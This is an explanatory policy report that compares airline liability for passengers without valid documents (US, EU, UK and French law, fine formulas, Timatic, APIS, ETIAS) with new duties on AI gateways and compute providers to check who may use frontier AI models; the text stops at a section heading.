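# Airline Liability for Improperly Documented Passengers as a Model for Checking Who May Use Frontier AI

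## What is being compared, and why?

Carrier sanctions are the fines and other costs that a state imposes on a transport company, usually an airline, for bringing in an improperly documented passenger. This is a traveller who arrives without the valid passport, visa or travel authorisation that the destination requires. Because the airline pays when such a passenger lands, its staff check documents before departure, so a good part of immigration control takes place at check-in desks in other countries.

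Since 2023, governments and AI companies have begun to impose or propose similar checking duties on businesses that stand between frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and their would-be users. Some of these businesses rent out computing power, and others resell access to models built by others. Carrier sanctions are decades older, so they offer a record of what happens when a state makes private companies liable for other people's eligibility.

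### Two refusals

A traveller comes to a check-in desk with a valid passport and no visa. The agent looks up the destination's entry rules, finds that the traveller needs a visa, and declines to issue a boarding pass. Otherwise, border officers at the destination would have refused entry and the airline would have had to pay. Several countries, including the United States, fine the airline for each such passenger. These fines can reach 10,000 US dollars each, according to *Can AI Really Take Charge of Passenger Travel Compliance?* (2025), an article from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The article also counts rebooking and hotel costs and estimates that one mistake can wipe out a flight's profit. IATA sells a database of entry rules to airlines, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it presents the 10,000 dollars as a maximum.

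A gateway is a company that offers other companies' AI models through a single API (application programming interface, which lets software call a model). When a new customer sends requests for a frontier model, the gateway can forward or block them, but it may know very little about who is asking. At b.ai, a gateway that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun founded in 2026, customers log in with a blockchain identity and can pay anonymously. It passed two million users in under six months, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

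That way of working now conflicts with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which since 20 November 2026 have required any "model-access intermediary platform" to get the company's approval before it gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, including the GPT series behind ChatGPT. Approved platforms must match OpenAI's own safeguards, investigate suspected violations and help to enforce bans, so that a user banned from one platform cannot move to another. Huxiu concluded that b.ai would have to rebuild its service or give up GPT. In its developer documentation on cybersecurity, OpenAI also warns that if traffic looks suspicious, a business such as a gateway may lose access for its whole organisation, at least temporarily, unless it has given each end user a separate identifier, in which case only the user concerned may be cut off.

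An airline refusing to board a traveller and a company refusing someone access to a frontier AI model act under the same arrangement. A rule-maker wants to control who gets in but cannot reach the person in time. The traveller is still abroad, and becomes much harder for the state to deal with after landing. The AI user reaches the model through another company's account and gets an answer within seconds. In both cases a private company meets the person first and can easily refuse them, so the rule-maker penalises the company for accepting someone it should have refused. This creates an incentive for over-refusal, which means turning away eligible people because a wrong acceptance is worse for the company than a wrong refusal.

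A state fines the airline, whereas OpenAI imposed the gateway's duty by contract and its main penalty is to withdraw its own product. States have also acted on access to AI. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two AI models. The comparison with airlines is closer when a state makes the rule than when a developer does.

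### The layers between a model and its user

Suppose a lawyer in Lisbon asks a contract-review app a question. The app's maker buys access to an AI model from a gateway, which forwards the question to the model's developer, the firm that trained it. The developer runs the model on specialised chips, which it may rent from a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power over a network. The answer travels back by the same route.

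That is the longest form of the chain, and many users skip parts of it. Someone using ChatGPT deals directly with the developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to allow for all the routes. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use its own apps, businesses that call its API, customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of other firms' products that use Claude.

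Each company in the chain knows its immediate customer best. The app maker may have the lawyer's name and payment card. The gateway has an account for the app maker, the developer has one for the gateway, and the compute provider has one for the developer. The question therefore travels further up the chain than the name of the person who wrote it. An airline's check is easier because the agent sees the traveller and the passport at the same desk.

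OpenAI's approval rule applies to direct access to a model. An application that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval for that, though the rest of the policies still apply to it. The rule therefore covers the gateway but not the contract-review app, even though the app's maker could most easily identify the lawyer. Limiting the rule to direct access makes sense if the concern is customers who can send a model anything they like, but less sense if the concern is knowing who the users are.

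"Intermediary" also covers two different services in this chain, and proposals do not always keep them apart. One is renting out chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the fullest case for putting duties on the companies that do this. They want compute providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut customers off. They argue that few companies own or can afford to rent the data centres needed to train a frontier model, which hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. A regulator could therefore work through a small number of providers, far fewer than there are banks, and those providers could concentrate on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Providers already hold billing details and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this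 is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. To learn what data went into the model, the provider would need to see the customer's own code and data.

The other service is passing on a finished model, and a company that does this is a model-access intermediary, which may be a cloud marketplace, gateway, router or reseller. The argument from scale doesn't work for this service. A gateway may have millions of small customers, and a harmful request costs no more to send than a harmless one, so a threshold that lets a compute provider ignore nearly all its customers would make a gateway miss nearly all misuse. The danger also differs, because a customer who rents enough chips could train a model with no safeguards, while a gateway's customer gets a model that its developer has already trained to refuse some requests. The gateway's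 customer might still misuse that model or use its answers to train a copy. Huxiu reports that OpenAI describes two layers of protection, one inside the model and one in the systems and people around it, such as monitoring and abuse investigations. The first layer remains when an intermediary passes on the model, but the second depends on the intermediary.

Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but note that the same roles could help if a government chose to regulate such services. Egan and Heim's earlier *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) left room in the term for technology companies that use their own chips in-house and have no outside customer to check. One firm often both rents out computing power and sells access to models. Amazon and Google, for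 example, rent computing power to Anthropic and sell their own customers access to Claude. A rule for "cloud companies" has to specify which service it covers, because the checks that suit one are of little use for the other.

### Who counts as eligible

An eligible user is a person or organisation that the relevant rule allows to use a given model or chip. In air travel, the destination state decides who is eligible to enter and, in most doubtful cases, issues a document to prove it, so the check-in agent does not have to judge whether the traveller ought to be let in. The rules can still be unclear. IATA gives the example of a visa waiver for "tourism", which does not make clear whether cruise ship crew qualify, but a consulate can settle the point by telephone.

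AI has no equivalent of the visa, and rule-makers disagree on what to check. The June 2026 US order tested for nationality. Anthropic mainly tests for location, barring people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, from using Claude. It also tests for ownership. Anthropic tightened that test in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) because companies from those regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The rule bars any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. The version in force since 12 November 2026 also covers entities controlled by people or organisations in those regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

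These tests can give different results for the same user. A Chinese citizen living in Paris fails a nationality test for US access but passes a location test. An American working in Shanghai does the reverse. A Singapore company with a majority owner in Shenzhen passes on location and fails on ownership, and its staff could be of any nationality. A checker who substitutes one test for another will refuse some eligible people and let in some ineligible ones.

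The tests already seem hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic may ask for identity documents after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users who had verified themselves with Chinese passports. Some said that Anthropic then closed their accounts, and others said that they could still use Claude. These are users' own reports and do not establish what Anthropic considered in each case. But mixed results would be expected if a passport is serving as evidence about something other than nationality.

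Age is different again, because it can change what a user gets without deciding whether the user gets in, whereas an airline check-in desk can only board a passenger or refuse. OpenAI uses age prediction to give younger users extra protection. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give people it classifies as teens narrower answers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

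The last test, vetted purpose, is the closest to a visa. OpenAI bars the use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence unless it has reviewed and approved the use. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and an exception may cover only that partner and that use under those conditions. A visa likewise belongs to one holder and often to one purpose. But any airline can inspect a visa, while an approval in a contract between OpenAI and a government agency doesn't help a gateway decide whether to serve a stranger.

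### Strict liability, gatekeeper liability and know-your-customer duties

Strict liability does not depend on fault or knowledge. An airline under strict liability would owe the fine even if an excellent forgery had fooled a careful agent. Some laws cancel or reduce the fine if the company shows reasonable diligence, meaning the care that the particular law requires.

Gatekeeper liability means penalising a third party, such as a bar that serves a minor, for not blocking someone else's violation when it could have. It is separate from strict liability, under which the state need not prove fault, and a law can have either without the other. Carrier sanctions are gatekeeper liability because they penalise the airline for a passenger's missing visa, and the harsher forms are also strict.

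Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a company to establish who a customer is before serving them and to monitor the account afterwards. They come from banking. Many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions, according to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, about the US proposal for cloud companies. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, describes how similar checks could work in AI, with cloud providers checking AI developers and AI companies checking their users.

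Most writers on AI intermediaries use banking as their model. Heim and colleagues do list airlines among the industries that already act for regulators, noting that airlines must keep security plans and passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in specified cases. But those are security duties, and the passage does not mention fines for carrying passengers without visas or the cost of flying them home. No earlier author seems to have used carrier sanctions as a model for AI access, so the comparison has had no critics to correct it.

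The comparison is worth making because carrier sanctions and know-your-customer (KYC) rules penalise different things. KYC rules penalise a missing procedure, so a bank that never checks anyone is in breach from the first day, even if all its customers are honest. Somebody therefore has to write down which checks are enough. Carrier sanctions penalise a result and leave the method largely to the airline, so an airline that never checks anyone owes no fine until a passenger without papers lands. This works because an immigration officer examines passengers on arrival, which reveals most of the airline's mistakes within hours. Nobody examines an AI gateway's customers like this after it lets them through, so a gateway that gives an ineligible user access to a model may never find out.

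## How does the law make an airline pay for a passenger without valid documents?

The US rules show in most detail how carrier sanctions work, because Congress and the immigration agencies have revised them several times since 1924 and published their formulas. European and British law achieves a similar result with simpler rules and is more lenient toward airlines that accept a good forgery.

### The duty and the fine

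Section 273 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the 1952 statute that is still the basis of American immigration law, makes it unlawful to bring to the United States any foreigner who lacks a valid passport or, where the rules require one, an unexpired visa. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful bringing of aliens into United States*, applies to "any person", which covers captains, agents and charterers as well as airlines. Journeys from Canada and Mexico are exempt.

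The fine is a fixed sum for each passenger. Congress set it at $1,000 in 1952 and $3,000 in 1990, and has not changed the statutory figure since. But agencies must adjust such penalties for inflation, so the fine is now $7,093. The Department of Homeland Security's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2025) raised it to that amount from $6,913, an increase of about 2.6 per cent, and the new figure appears in section 280.53 of the immigration regulations. There was no increase for 2026. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data on which the law bases the calculation.

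On top of the fine, the airline must pay the government an amount equal to the passenger's fare from the first departure point on the ticket to the port of arrival. The government passes this money to the passenger. If an officer admits the passenger or lets them land temporarily, the airline keeps the fare but still owes the fine, because the violation is carrying someone without valid documents.

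In 1996, Congress barred carriers from accepting any payment that they will keep or return depending on whether the passenger gets in. An airline therefore cannot protect itself by taking a deposit from a doubtful passenger and keeping it if the officer refuses entry.

The government can also make an airline pay quickly by withholding clearance, the permission an aircraft needs to depart, until officials have decided on the fine and the airline has paid it. To free the aircraft sooner, the airline has to deposit the money or post a bond.

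### How strict the liability is

The Immigration and Naturalization Service's *Screening Requirements of Carriers* (1998) traces the penalty for bringing in passengers without valid documents to section 16 of the Immigration Act of 1924, which applied only to carriers of immigrants. The 1952 Act extended it to carriers of visitors. Until 1994 the Service, which ran US immigration control until 2003, would not reduce a fine, and would cancel one only if the carrier showed reasonable diligence.

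Section 273 defines that defence narrowly. The carrier must prove that, before the last departure for the United States, it did not know, and could not have found out by reasonable diligence, that the passenger was a foreigner who needed a valid passport or visa. An airline that mistook a foreigner for an American citizen fits this definition easily. An airline that accepted an excellent forged visa has a harder case, since it knew that the passenger was foreign and needed a visa.

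In *Matter of "M/V Emma"* (Milhollan, Maniatis and colleagues, 1981), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied the rule to the owner of a private boat. Rene Rodriguez had sailed to Cuba with two associates in April 1980, during the boatlift, to bring back ten of their relatives. The Cuban authorities let three of them board and then put eight strangers on the boat. Rodriguez arrived at Key West in June with eleven passengers and no visas, and an immigration official fined him $10,000, or $1,000 each for ten of the passengers.

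Rodriguez argued that he should not pay for passengers whom the Cuban authorities had forced on him, and that the US government had implicitly agreed to the boatlift by not stopping it. The Board rejected both arguments. It held that intentions were irrelevant and that the carrier becomes "in effect, an insurer" of its passengers' compliance with the visa rules. Rodriguez had not shown reasonable diligence either, because he had made no inquiries and a prudent person would not have put his boat at the mercy of the Cuban authorities in such chaos. The Board also noted that it had no power to reduce the fine, only to cancel it or uphold it in full.

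This is strict liability with a narrow exception. The rule was hard on Rodriguez, but it was simple to administer because officials needed only the arrival forms, which recorded eleven foreigners without visas.

### From notice to appeal

*Imposition and Collection of Fines*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the administrative procedure an airline can use to contest a fine. The government first serves a notice of intention to fine (Form I-79). The airline then has 30 days to file a sworn defence with its evidence, and officials can extend this by another 30 days for good cause. The airline can also ask for an interview.

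An immigration officer writes a report with findings and a recommendation, and a more senior official accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the official imposes the fine, the airline gets written reasons and can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. An airline that neither answers the notice nor asks for an interview loses its right to appeal the fine. It can still apply for a reduction within 30 days of receiving the decision, and can appeal if officials deny the application.

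Appeals may take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security's *Imposition and Collection of Civil Penalties for Certain Immigration-Related Violations* (2025) reports that the Board of Immigration Appeals had 160,098 cases pending in early 2025, up from 37,285 in 2015, and often took years to decide one. Most of these cases don't involve airlines. The department moved three types of fines on individual migrants to a separate procedure with its own appeals, partly to avoid this backlog, but kept airline fines under the existing procedure.

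### Paying less for a good record

Airlines had long complained that careful and careless carriers paid the same fine. In 1994 Congress allowed the government to reduce, refund or waive a fine if the carrier had screened all its passengers by approved procedures, or if other circumstances justified it. The Immigration and Naturalization Service issued detailed rules for this in 1998, in part 273 of title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

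*Aliens and Nationality*, a copy of the regulations on the customs reference site CustomsMobile, lists the screening steps. Before a passenger boards, airline staff must check that the passport is valid and unexpired, that the passenger is its rightful holder, and that any necessary visa is valid. They must refuse boarding to anyone whose documents fail. If they suspect fraud, they should ask further questions, and at high-risk airports they should check documents again at the gate when necessary. The airline must also send visa numbers to the US government with its advance passenger information.

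To have a fine reduced, an airline must show that it followed these steps for everyone on the flight, not only for the passenger without valid documents. Officials then weigh the effectiveness of the airline's screening, its history of violations and payments, and any extenuating circumstances, according to eCFR's *General criteria used for reduction, refund, or waiver of fines*.

Airlines can avoid applying case by case by signing a screening agreement, officially a memorandum of understanding, which brings automatic reductions. The current version is in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Mitigation of Carrier Fines for Transporting Aliens Without Proper Documents* (2010). This agency took over airport immigration checks when Congress abolished the older Service. It gives each airline a score:

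performance level = 1,000 × (violations in the year ÷ documented visitors carried in the year)

A lower score is better. The agency compares the score with two benchmarks, which it can adjust to keep them realistic. The easier one starts from the combined score of all airlines, and the harder one starts from the combined score of only the airlines that meet the easier one. An airline that has signed the agreement and complies with it gets 25 per cent off each fine if it meets the easier benchmark and 50 per cent off if it meets the harder one.

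If an airline carried 500,000 documented visitors in a year and 50 improperly documented passengers, its score would be 0.10. With benchmarks of 0.15 and 0.08, it would pay 75 per cent of each fine. With ten fewer violations, its score would be 0.08 and it would pay half. Signatories that miss both benchmarks still get 25 per cent off, but the agency can end the agreement if their violations are excessive.

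Most airlines qualify for a reduced fine. The agency tested its new benchmarks on 2006 data and found that 82 per cent of carriers would be eligible for a reduction, down from 87 per cent under the old ones. The old benchmarks were based on 1994 figures and had not been updated since, although airlines had improved a great deal. Recalculating them with 2005 figures gave much stricter results, so the agency chose values between the old benchmarks and the recalculated ones.

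In return for the discount, airlines accept duties that go well beyond looking at passports:

- They train staff, check documents again at the boarding gate, and use aids such as ultraviolet lights and magnifiers.
- They answer for contract staff, and for passengers who bought their tickets from someone else.
- They let US officials inspect their procedures at foreign airports, where local authorities permit it.
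- They try to warn other airlines at the same airport about a passenger they have refused.
- They report how many improperly documented passengers they have stopped, and pay fines and fees within 30 days of billing.

These duties bring the US regime closer to know-your-customer rules. An airline is still fined for bringing a passenger without valid documents, but the size of the fine depends partly on the airline's procedures. To get a lower fine, the airline must accept inspection and follow the government's list.

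Airlines disliked the scoring method from the start, and fourteen of the fifteen responses to the 1996 draft objected to it. Some complained that it "pitted" carriers against one another, since each airline's benchmark depended on how the others performed. Others argued that airlines that screened everyone properly should pay nothing, because Congress had meant the 1994 change to give complete relief. The Service answered that Congress had written that fines "may" be reduced, leaving the amount to the government's discretion. It saw the fine as a negative incentive and the discount as a positive one.

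The airlines had a fair point about complete relief. Canada's scheme, on which the Service loosely based its own, gave airlines 25 per cent off for signing an agreement and up to 100 per cent off for good performance. The US agreement can't remove liability altogether. Its automatic reduction is 50 per cent, though an airline can ask for more in a particular case. Even an airline with the best possible procedures therefore usually pays something for forgeries it could not have caught.

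The score counts the improperly documented passengers an airline carried, but not the eligible travellers it wrongly refused. When an airline applies to join the scheme, its list of intercepted passengers even counts as evidence of good screening, so refusing doubtful cases can only help its record.

### Who pays for the journey back

Section 241 of the same Act makes the airline pay return costs, and it covers more passengers than the fine does. Under the rules in the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*, an airline must take back a foreigner whom the authorities order removed on arrival, normally at once and to the country where the passenger boarded, and must pay for the flight. If the passenger has to travel with another company, the government can pay and sue the first airline for the money. The airline also pays for an escort if the passenger's physical or mental condition requires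 one.

This duty applies even when the passenger has a valid visa. If an officer refuses them entry for another reason, such as a criminal record, the airline must still fly them home, and reasonable diligence is no defence. An airline that fails to take the passenger back, or to pay the removal costs, faces a separate penalty, now $3,988.

The airline's liability for detention costs is more limited. It pays to house and detain a refused passenger awaiting the return flight, but under the Act it owes nothing if the passenger held an immigrant visa or a visitor's visa used within 120 days of issue. If the visitor's visa was older, the airline avoids these costs only by showing that reasonable care before boarding could not have revealed the problem. Congress thus lets airlines rely on a recent visa but expects them to examine an older one more closely.

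The regulations, according to FindLaw's *Notice to transportation line of alien's removal*, provide that if the airline wishes, the government will keep the passenger in custody for seven days after the removal order while the airline arranges a flight. If the airline has not arranged one after three of those days, officials may do so and bill the airline. An airline that refuses to take the passenger pays for all detention after its refusal.

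The government pays for other detention from the Immigration User Fee Account, which Congress created in 1986. The account pays for immigration inspections at airports and seaports and for detaining and deporting people whom officers find inadmissible, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Airline fines go into the same account, so they help pay for the inspections that find passengers without valid documents.

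The airline's responsibility usually ends once an officer has admitted the passenger, and the government pays for any later removal. However, if the authorities order a visitor removed within five years of admission, on a ground that already existed when the visitor entered, they may charge the airline for the flight out of the country.

### One refused passenger in dollars

In this example, a passenger pays $900 for a one-way flight to New York but lacks the required visa, and the officer refuses entry. The airline fails to put the passenger on the first return flight, so the passenger spends two nights in detention at the airline's expense. Detention costs $200 a night, and the return seat costs the airline $600. These amounts are illustrative, but the fine and its reductions are those set by law. The calculation reduces only the fine, not the fare repayment.

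| Cost to the airline | No reduction | 25 per cent off | 50 per cent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $7,093 | $5,320 | $3,547 |
| Fare repaid to the passenger | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Return seat | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Two nights' detention | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$8,993** | **$7,220** | **$5,447** |

The largest discount halves the fine but cuts the total by only 39 per cent. The airline could have saved $400 by flying the passenger back the same day. Staff time and any hotel or rebooking costs of the kind IATA mentions would be extra.

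The same figures show how the fine affects an agent's decision. If the airline refuses the passenger, it loses a $900 sale. If it accepts the passenger and the documents turn out to be valid, it keeps the $900. If they turn out to be invalid, it is worse off by the total in the table than if they had been valid. Without a reduction, carrying the passenger makes financial sense only if the chance of a problem is below about 10 per cent ($900 ÷ $8,993). With the 50 per cent reduction, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. An airline that considered only money would therefore turn away a traveller who was 85 per cent likely to be eligible, unless it had the discount. This assumes the seat would otherwise fly empty. If the airline could sell it to someone else, refusal would cost even less.

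### Europe, Britain and the international standard

In the European Union, the basic rule is Article 26 of the Schengen Convention, the 1990 agreement behind Europe's common border. Airlines must take the necessary measures to ensure that passengers have the documents they need for entry, and must take back anyone a state refuses to admit. States must penalise carriers that bring in people without those documents, subject to the states' obligations under the Refugee Convention.

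Directive 2001/51/EC required each member state to penalise airlines that breach this duty, using one of three types of penalty. A state could set a maximum fine of at least €5,000 per passenger, a minimum fine of at least €3,000 per passenger, or a maximum lump sum of at least €500,000 per infringement, regardless of the number of passengers. An airline that cannot return a passenger immediately must find and pay for other transport or, failing that, cover the cost of the passenger's stay and return. States may also add measures such as seizing the aircraft or suspending the operating licence.

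In the United Kingdom, section 40 of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 lets the Home Office charge an airline a flat £2,000 for each passenger who arrives without proper documents. The airline owes nothing if it shows that the passenger produced the documents when boarding, and a false document counts as genuine for this purpose unless its falsity was reasonably apparent. This defence therefore covers a careful agent deceived by a skilled forger, a case that the wording of the American defence fits poorly. Even when the airline owes no charge, it may have to fly the passenger back.

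The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, underlies the national rules. Its Annex 9, on moving passengers and goods through airports, makes the airline responsible for removing a passenger who is refused entry, either to the place where the journey began or to anywhere else that will admit them. If the passenger was improperly documented, the airline also pays for their custody and care once the state has handed them back for removal. The state pays in other cases, including those where the airline lacked the expertise to detect the fault in the documents.

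Under Annex 9, states also should not fine an airline that can show it took the necessary precautions, and the annex recommends that they reduce penalties for airlines that cooperate under agreements like the American one. The US rule is stricter, because proof of good screening generally reduces the fine but does not cancel it. The Annex 9 standard has limited force because the Convention lets a state depart from it by notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that maintains the annexes.

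### Does the airline become a border guard?

Air France has twice asked France's Constitutional Council to strike down parts of this regime. Both times it argued, among other things, that the law gave police powers to a private business. Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man provides for a public force, and the Council has long read it as forbidding the state to delegate general policing powers that depend on that force.

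The first case, decision 2019-810 QPC of October 2019, concerned the fine, which could reach €10,000 per passenger. French law excused the airline if it showed that the passenger had presented the documents at boarding and that they had no obvious irregularity. It also excused the airline if France had admitted the passenger on an asylum claim that was not manifestly unfounded. The Council upheld the fine and found it proportionate. It held that an obvious irregularity is one that an airline employee paying normal attention would notice, so Parliament had not made airlines partners in the checks that state officers carry out under their own powers.

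The argument that airlines are not doing police work depends on how little the law expects of the agent. It would be much harder to make if airlines had to detect every forgery or judge whether a traveller really intended to go home. Even so, the distinction between checking documents and police work is clearer in law than at the check-in desk, where an agent's refusal stops a traveller from flying, whoever formally holds the power to police the border.

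Decision 2021-940 QPC of October 2021 concerned the return duty. Air France objected to having to fly back people whose behaviour might endanger others on board, and argued that the law in effect required it to use force on them. Because the French provisions implemented a precise requirement of EU law, the Constitutional Council could review them only against principles inherent in France's constitutional identity. It held that the ban on delegating police powers to private parties is such a principle, the first it had identified.

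The Council still upheld the law. It held that only the state's border authorities can decide to send a person back, and that they remain responsible for guarding and restraining anyone who resists. The airline only has to accept the person and provide the transport, and the captain keeps the power to remove a passenger who endangers the flight.

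## How does an airline know whom to refuse?

To avoid carrier sanctions, an airline has to determine before departure which documents the destination requires from each passenger and whether the passenger really holds them. Check-in agents once did this with a rule book and a careful look at the passport. Airlines now look up the rules in a commercial database and, on many routes, send the passenger's details to the destination government, whose computer replies within seconds. These replies make mistakes rarer, but the airline usually still pays for those that remain.

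### From booking to the gate

Suppose a French engineer books a week's holiday in New York. French citizens need no visa for a short visit to the United States, but they must get approval online from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) through its Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA).

The airline first has to find the rule. Its check-in system sends the engineer's nationality, document type and route to Timatic, IATA's database of entry rules, which returns the requirements for that combination. Keeping Timatic correct is laborious because, according to IATA, governments often announce changes in plain-text notices or scanned PDFs, two ministries may publish conflicting versions, and clarifications sometimes come after the first flights have landed. IATA therefore relies on a network of thousands of officials and airline staff, and enters a change only when its sources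 have confirmed it in writing. IATA, which sells Timatic, says it publishes a change every six minutes on average. Even if the true rate were much lower, an agent could not keep up from memory.

Next, the agent or a scanner reads the two lines of characters at the foot of the passport's photo page. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the format, so a scanner in Nairobi can read a Norwegian passport. Some of the characters are check digits, which are calculated from other characters. For a birth date of 14 February 1985, which appears as 850214, the scanner multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results to get 92, and keeps the last digit, 2. If the passport shows a different digit, either the scanner has misread the page or a forger has got the digit wrong. A competent forger can calculate the right digit, so this check doesn't catch every fake.

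The airline then sends each passenger's name, birth date, sex, citizenship and passport details to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to CBP's Federal Register proposal *Advance Passenger Information System* (2023). It does this between 72 hours and 30 minutes before departure, or up to the closing of the doors if it sends each passenger's details separately. CBP compares the details with the terrorist watch list and law enforcement databases.

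The reply to the airline is "cleared", "not-cleared" or "selectee", which means that the passenger needs extra screening. Under regulations in eCFR, an airline must not issue a boarding pass to a "not-cleared" passenger. This reply is binding but covers only security. A traveller with no criminal connections could be "cleared" without a visa, and the airline could still be fined for carrying them.

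Since 2013, airlines have been able to join the Document Validation Program, a voluntary scheme that adds a second reply about the passenger's documents. CBP checks them against its records of US passports, visas, permanent resident cards and ESTA approvals. These checks have led airlines to refuse passengers whom an agent with only the paper documents might well have boarded. In 2016 an airline refused seven passengers on one flight after CBP could not validate their documents, and investigators later found that all seven were using visa numbers reported lost or stolen. In 2017 another airline refused a man whose visa looked authentic and bore his name, but whose birth date differed from the one in CBP's records, probably because the visa belonged to his father, who had the same name.

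The records that CBP lists all concern documents or approvals that the United States issued. CBP can confirm the engineer's ESTA approval, but the agent still has to judge whether the French passport is genuine. The agent must also check the cover for the chip symbol that marks an electronic passport, which visa-free entry requires. A CBP notice to carriers shows two Chilean passports, one with the symbol and one without, and only the first qualifies.

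At the gate, the agent has to check that the document was issued to the traveller. CBP's bulletin *Sex Codes "M" or "F" in Systems* (2025) reminds airlines that they are responsible for this check, and for checking that the transmitted data match the document and that the document appears valid. Some airlines are testing a way to automate part of this work. In the test, which CBP (2025) extended to February 2027, a government service compares the traveller's face with photographs on file. If the face matches, the service returns "clear", and if it doesn't, the traveller goes to a manual document check, according to Biometric Update's *New CBP rule paves the way for nationwide biometric exit system*.

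### Permission that exists only as a record

An ESTA approval is a record in a government database, linked to a passport number. A printout proves little because the government may have cancelled the approval after the printout was made. The airline therefore needs to check the approval with the government.

Britain's version is the Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA), which the Home Office introduced in 2023 and extended to most European visitors in April 2025. The Home Office announced that from 25 February 2026 visitors who needed an ETA would be unable to board without one. Both the American and British authorisations are in use in late 2026.

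The European Union's equivalent, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), has not launched yet. The EU postponed it again in August 2026 without setting a date (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and by October a launch before the end of the year had become unlikely (Rowland, *ETIAS*, 2026). An authorisation will cost €20 and last for three years or until the passport expires (Politis, *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date*).

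The Entry/Exit System, a separate EU database, has been in full operation since 10 April 2026, according to Caribbean News Digital's *La Unión Europea mantiene la incertidumbre sobre la fecha de lanzamiento*. Border officers record when short-stay visitors from outside the EU arrive and leave, along with their fingerprints and a facial image, instead of stamping their passports. Nine member states got extra time to enforce the system fully after a grace period ended in September, as Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*. In December the travel industry was still calling the queues "unacceptable", according to Cudahy (2026) in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*.

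Those queues are at the border, after the flight, but airlines use the system earlier, through a web service called the carrier interface. They have had to use it since the same date in April, according to Identity Week's *Air carrier interface integrated into EES strategy* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1409* (2022), an airline can submit a passenger's passport details and itinerary from 48 hours before departure, and it receives "OK", "Not OK" or "Not applicable". *Carrier Interface Overview* (2023), from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, gives a response time of two seconds for one passenger and four seconds for up to 99.

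For now, the interface mainly checks whether travellers with single-entry or double-entry visas have already used all their entries. In one of eu-LISA's examples, a Chinese tourist enters Spain on a single-entry visa and then plans a cruise that calls at Turkey before returning to the EU. The interface returns "Not OK" because the tourist has used the one entry, even though the visa may not have expired, and the cruise line refuses boarding. An American tourist gets "Not applicable", because Americans need no visa and ETIAS isn't running yet.

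A passenger may be entitled to travel even when the interface returns "Not OK". Another of the examples is an Indian citizen with a residence permit from an EU country. The interface returns "Not OK" because it finds no short-stay visa, but the permit entitles the passenger to enter, so the agent has to inspect it and override the reply. According to eu-LISA's summary of the *Carriers Working Group of 10 February 2025* (2025), the airline must check manually after a "Not OK" reply and, if needed, ask for further documents. An airline that treated the reply as final would refuse eligible passengers, and no one at the border would see them.

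### From judging paper to querying the state

The change took about twenty-five years. When Congress passed its aviation security law in November 2001, airlines were sending passenger lists to the US government voluntarily, according to a customs rule on GovInfo. The new law made the lists compulsory but only required airlines to send them before the aircraft landed, so officers could prepare for the arrival of a suspicious passenger who was already in the air.

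A rule from CBP (2007) moved the check to before departure. Airlines had to either send the full passenger list at least 30 minutes before closing the doors, or send each passenger's details at check-in and wait for a reply. Document validation followed in 2013, and the EU made queries compulsory in 2026.

With these systems, a forged visa good enough to fool an agent now also has to match a record that the forger can't edit. Agents still have to deal with impostors carrying genuine documents, foreign passports that the destination can't verify from its own records, and travellers with an unusual right to enter. These cases are harder to automate.

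States have been slower to take over the decision to refuse a passenger. CBP's 2023 proposal would make document validation compulsory. If an airline could not resolve a mismatch, for instance by sending a different spelling of the passenger's name from a second document, it would have to contact CBP before issuing a boarding pass. But CBP would only recommend that the airline refuse the passenger. According to a footnote in the proposal, CBP cannot require the airline to deny boarding, though an airline that ignores the advice still risks the fine and return costs. CBP does not seem to have issued a final rule.

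The ETIAS regulation similarly separates the airline's check from the decision on entry. Under its chapter *Use of ETIAS by Carriers*, the "OK" or "Not OK" an airline receives is not a decision to allow or refuse entry. The airline has to request this answer, but a border officer decides after the flight.

### Who answers for an error

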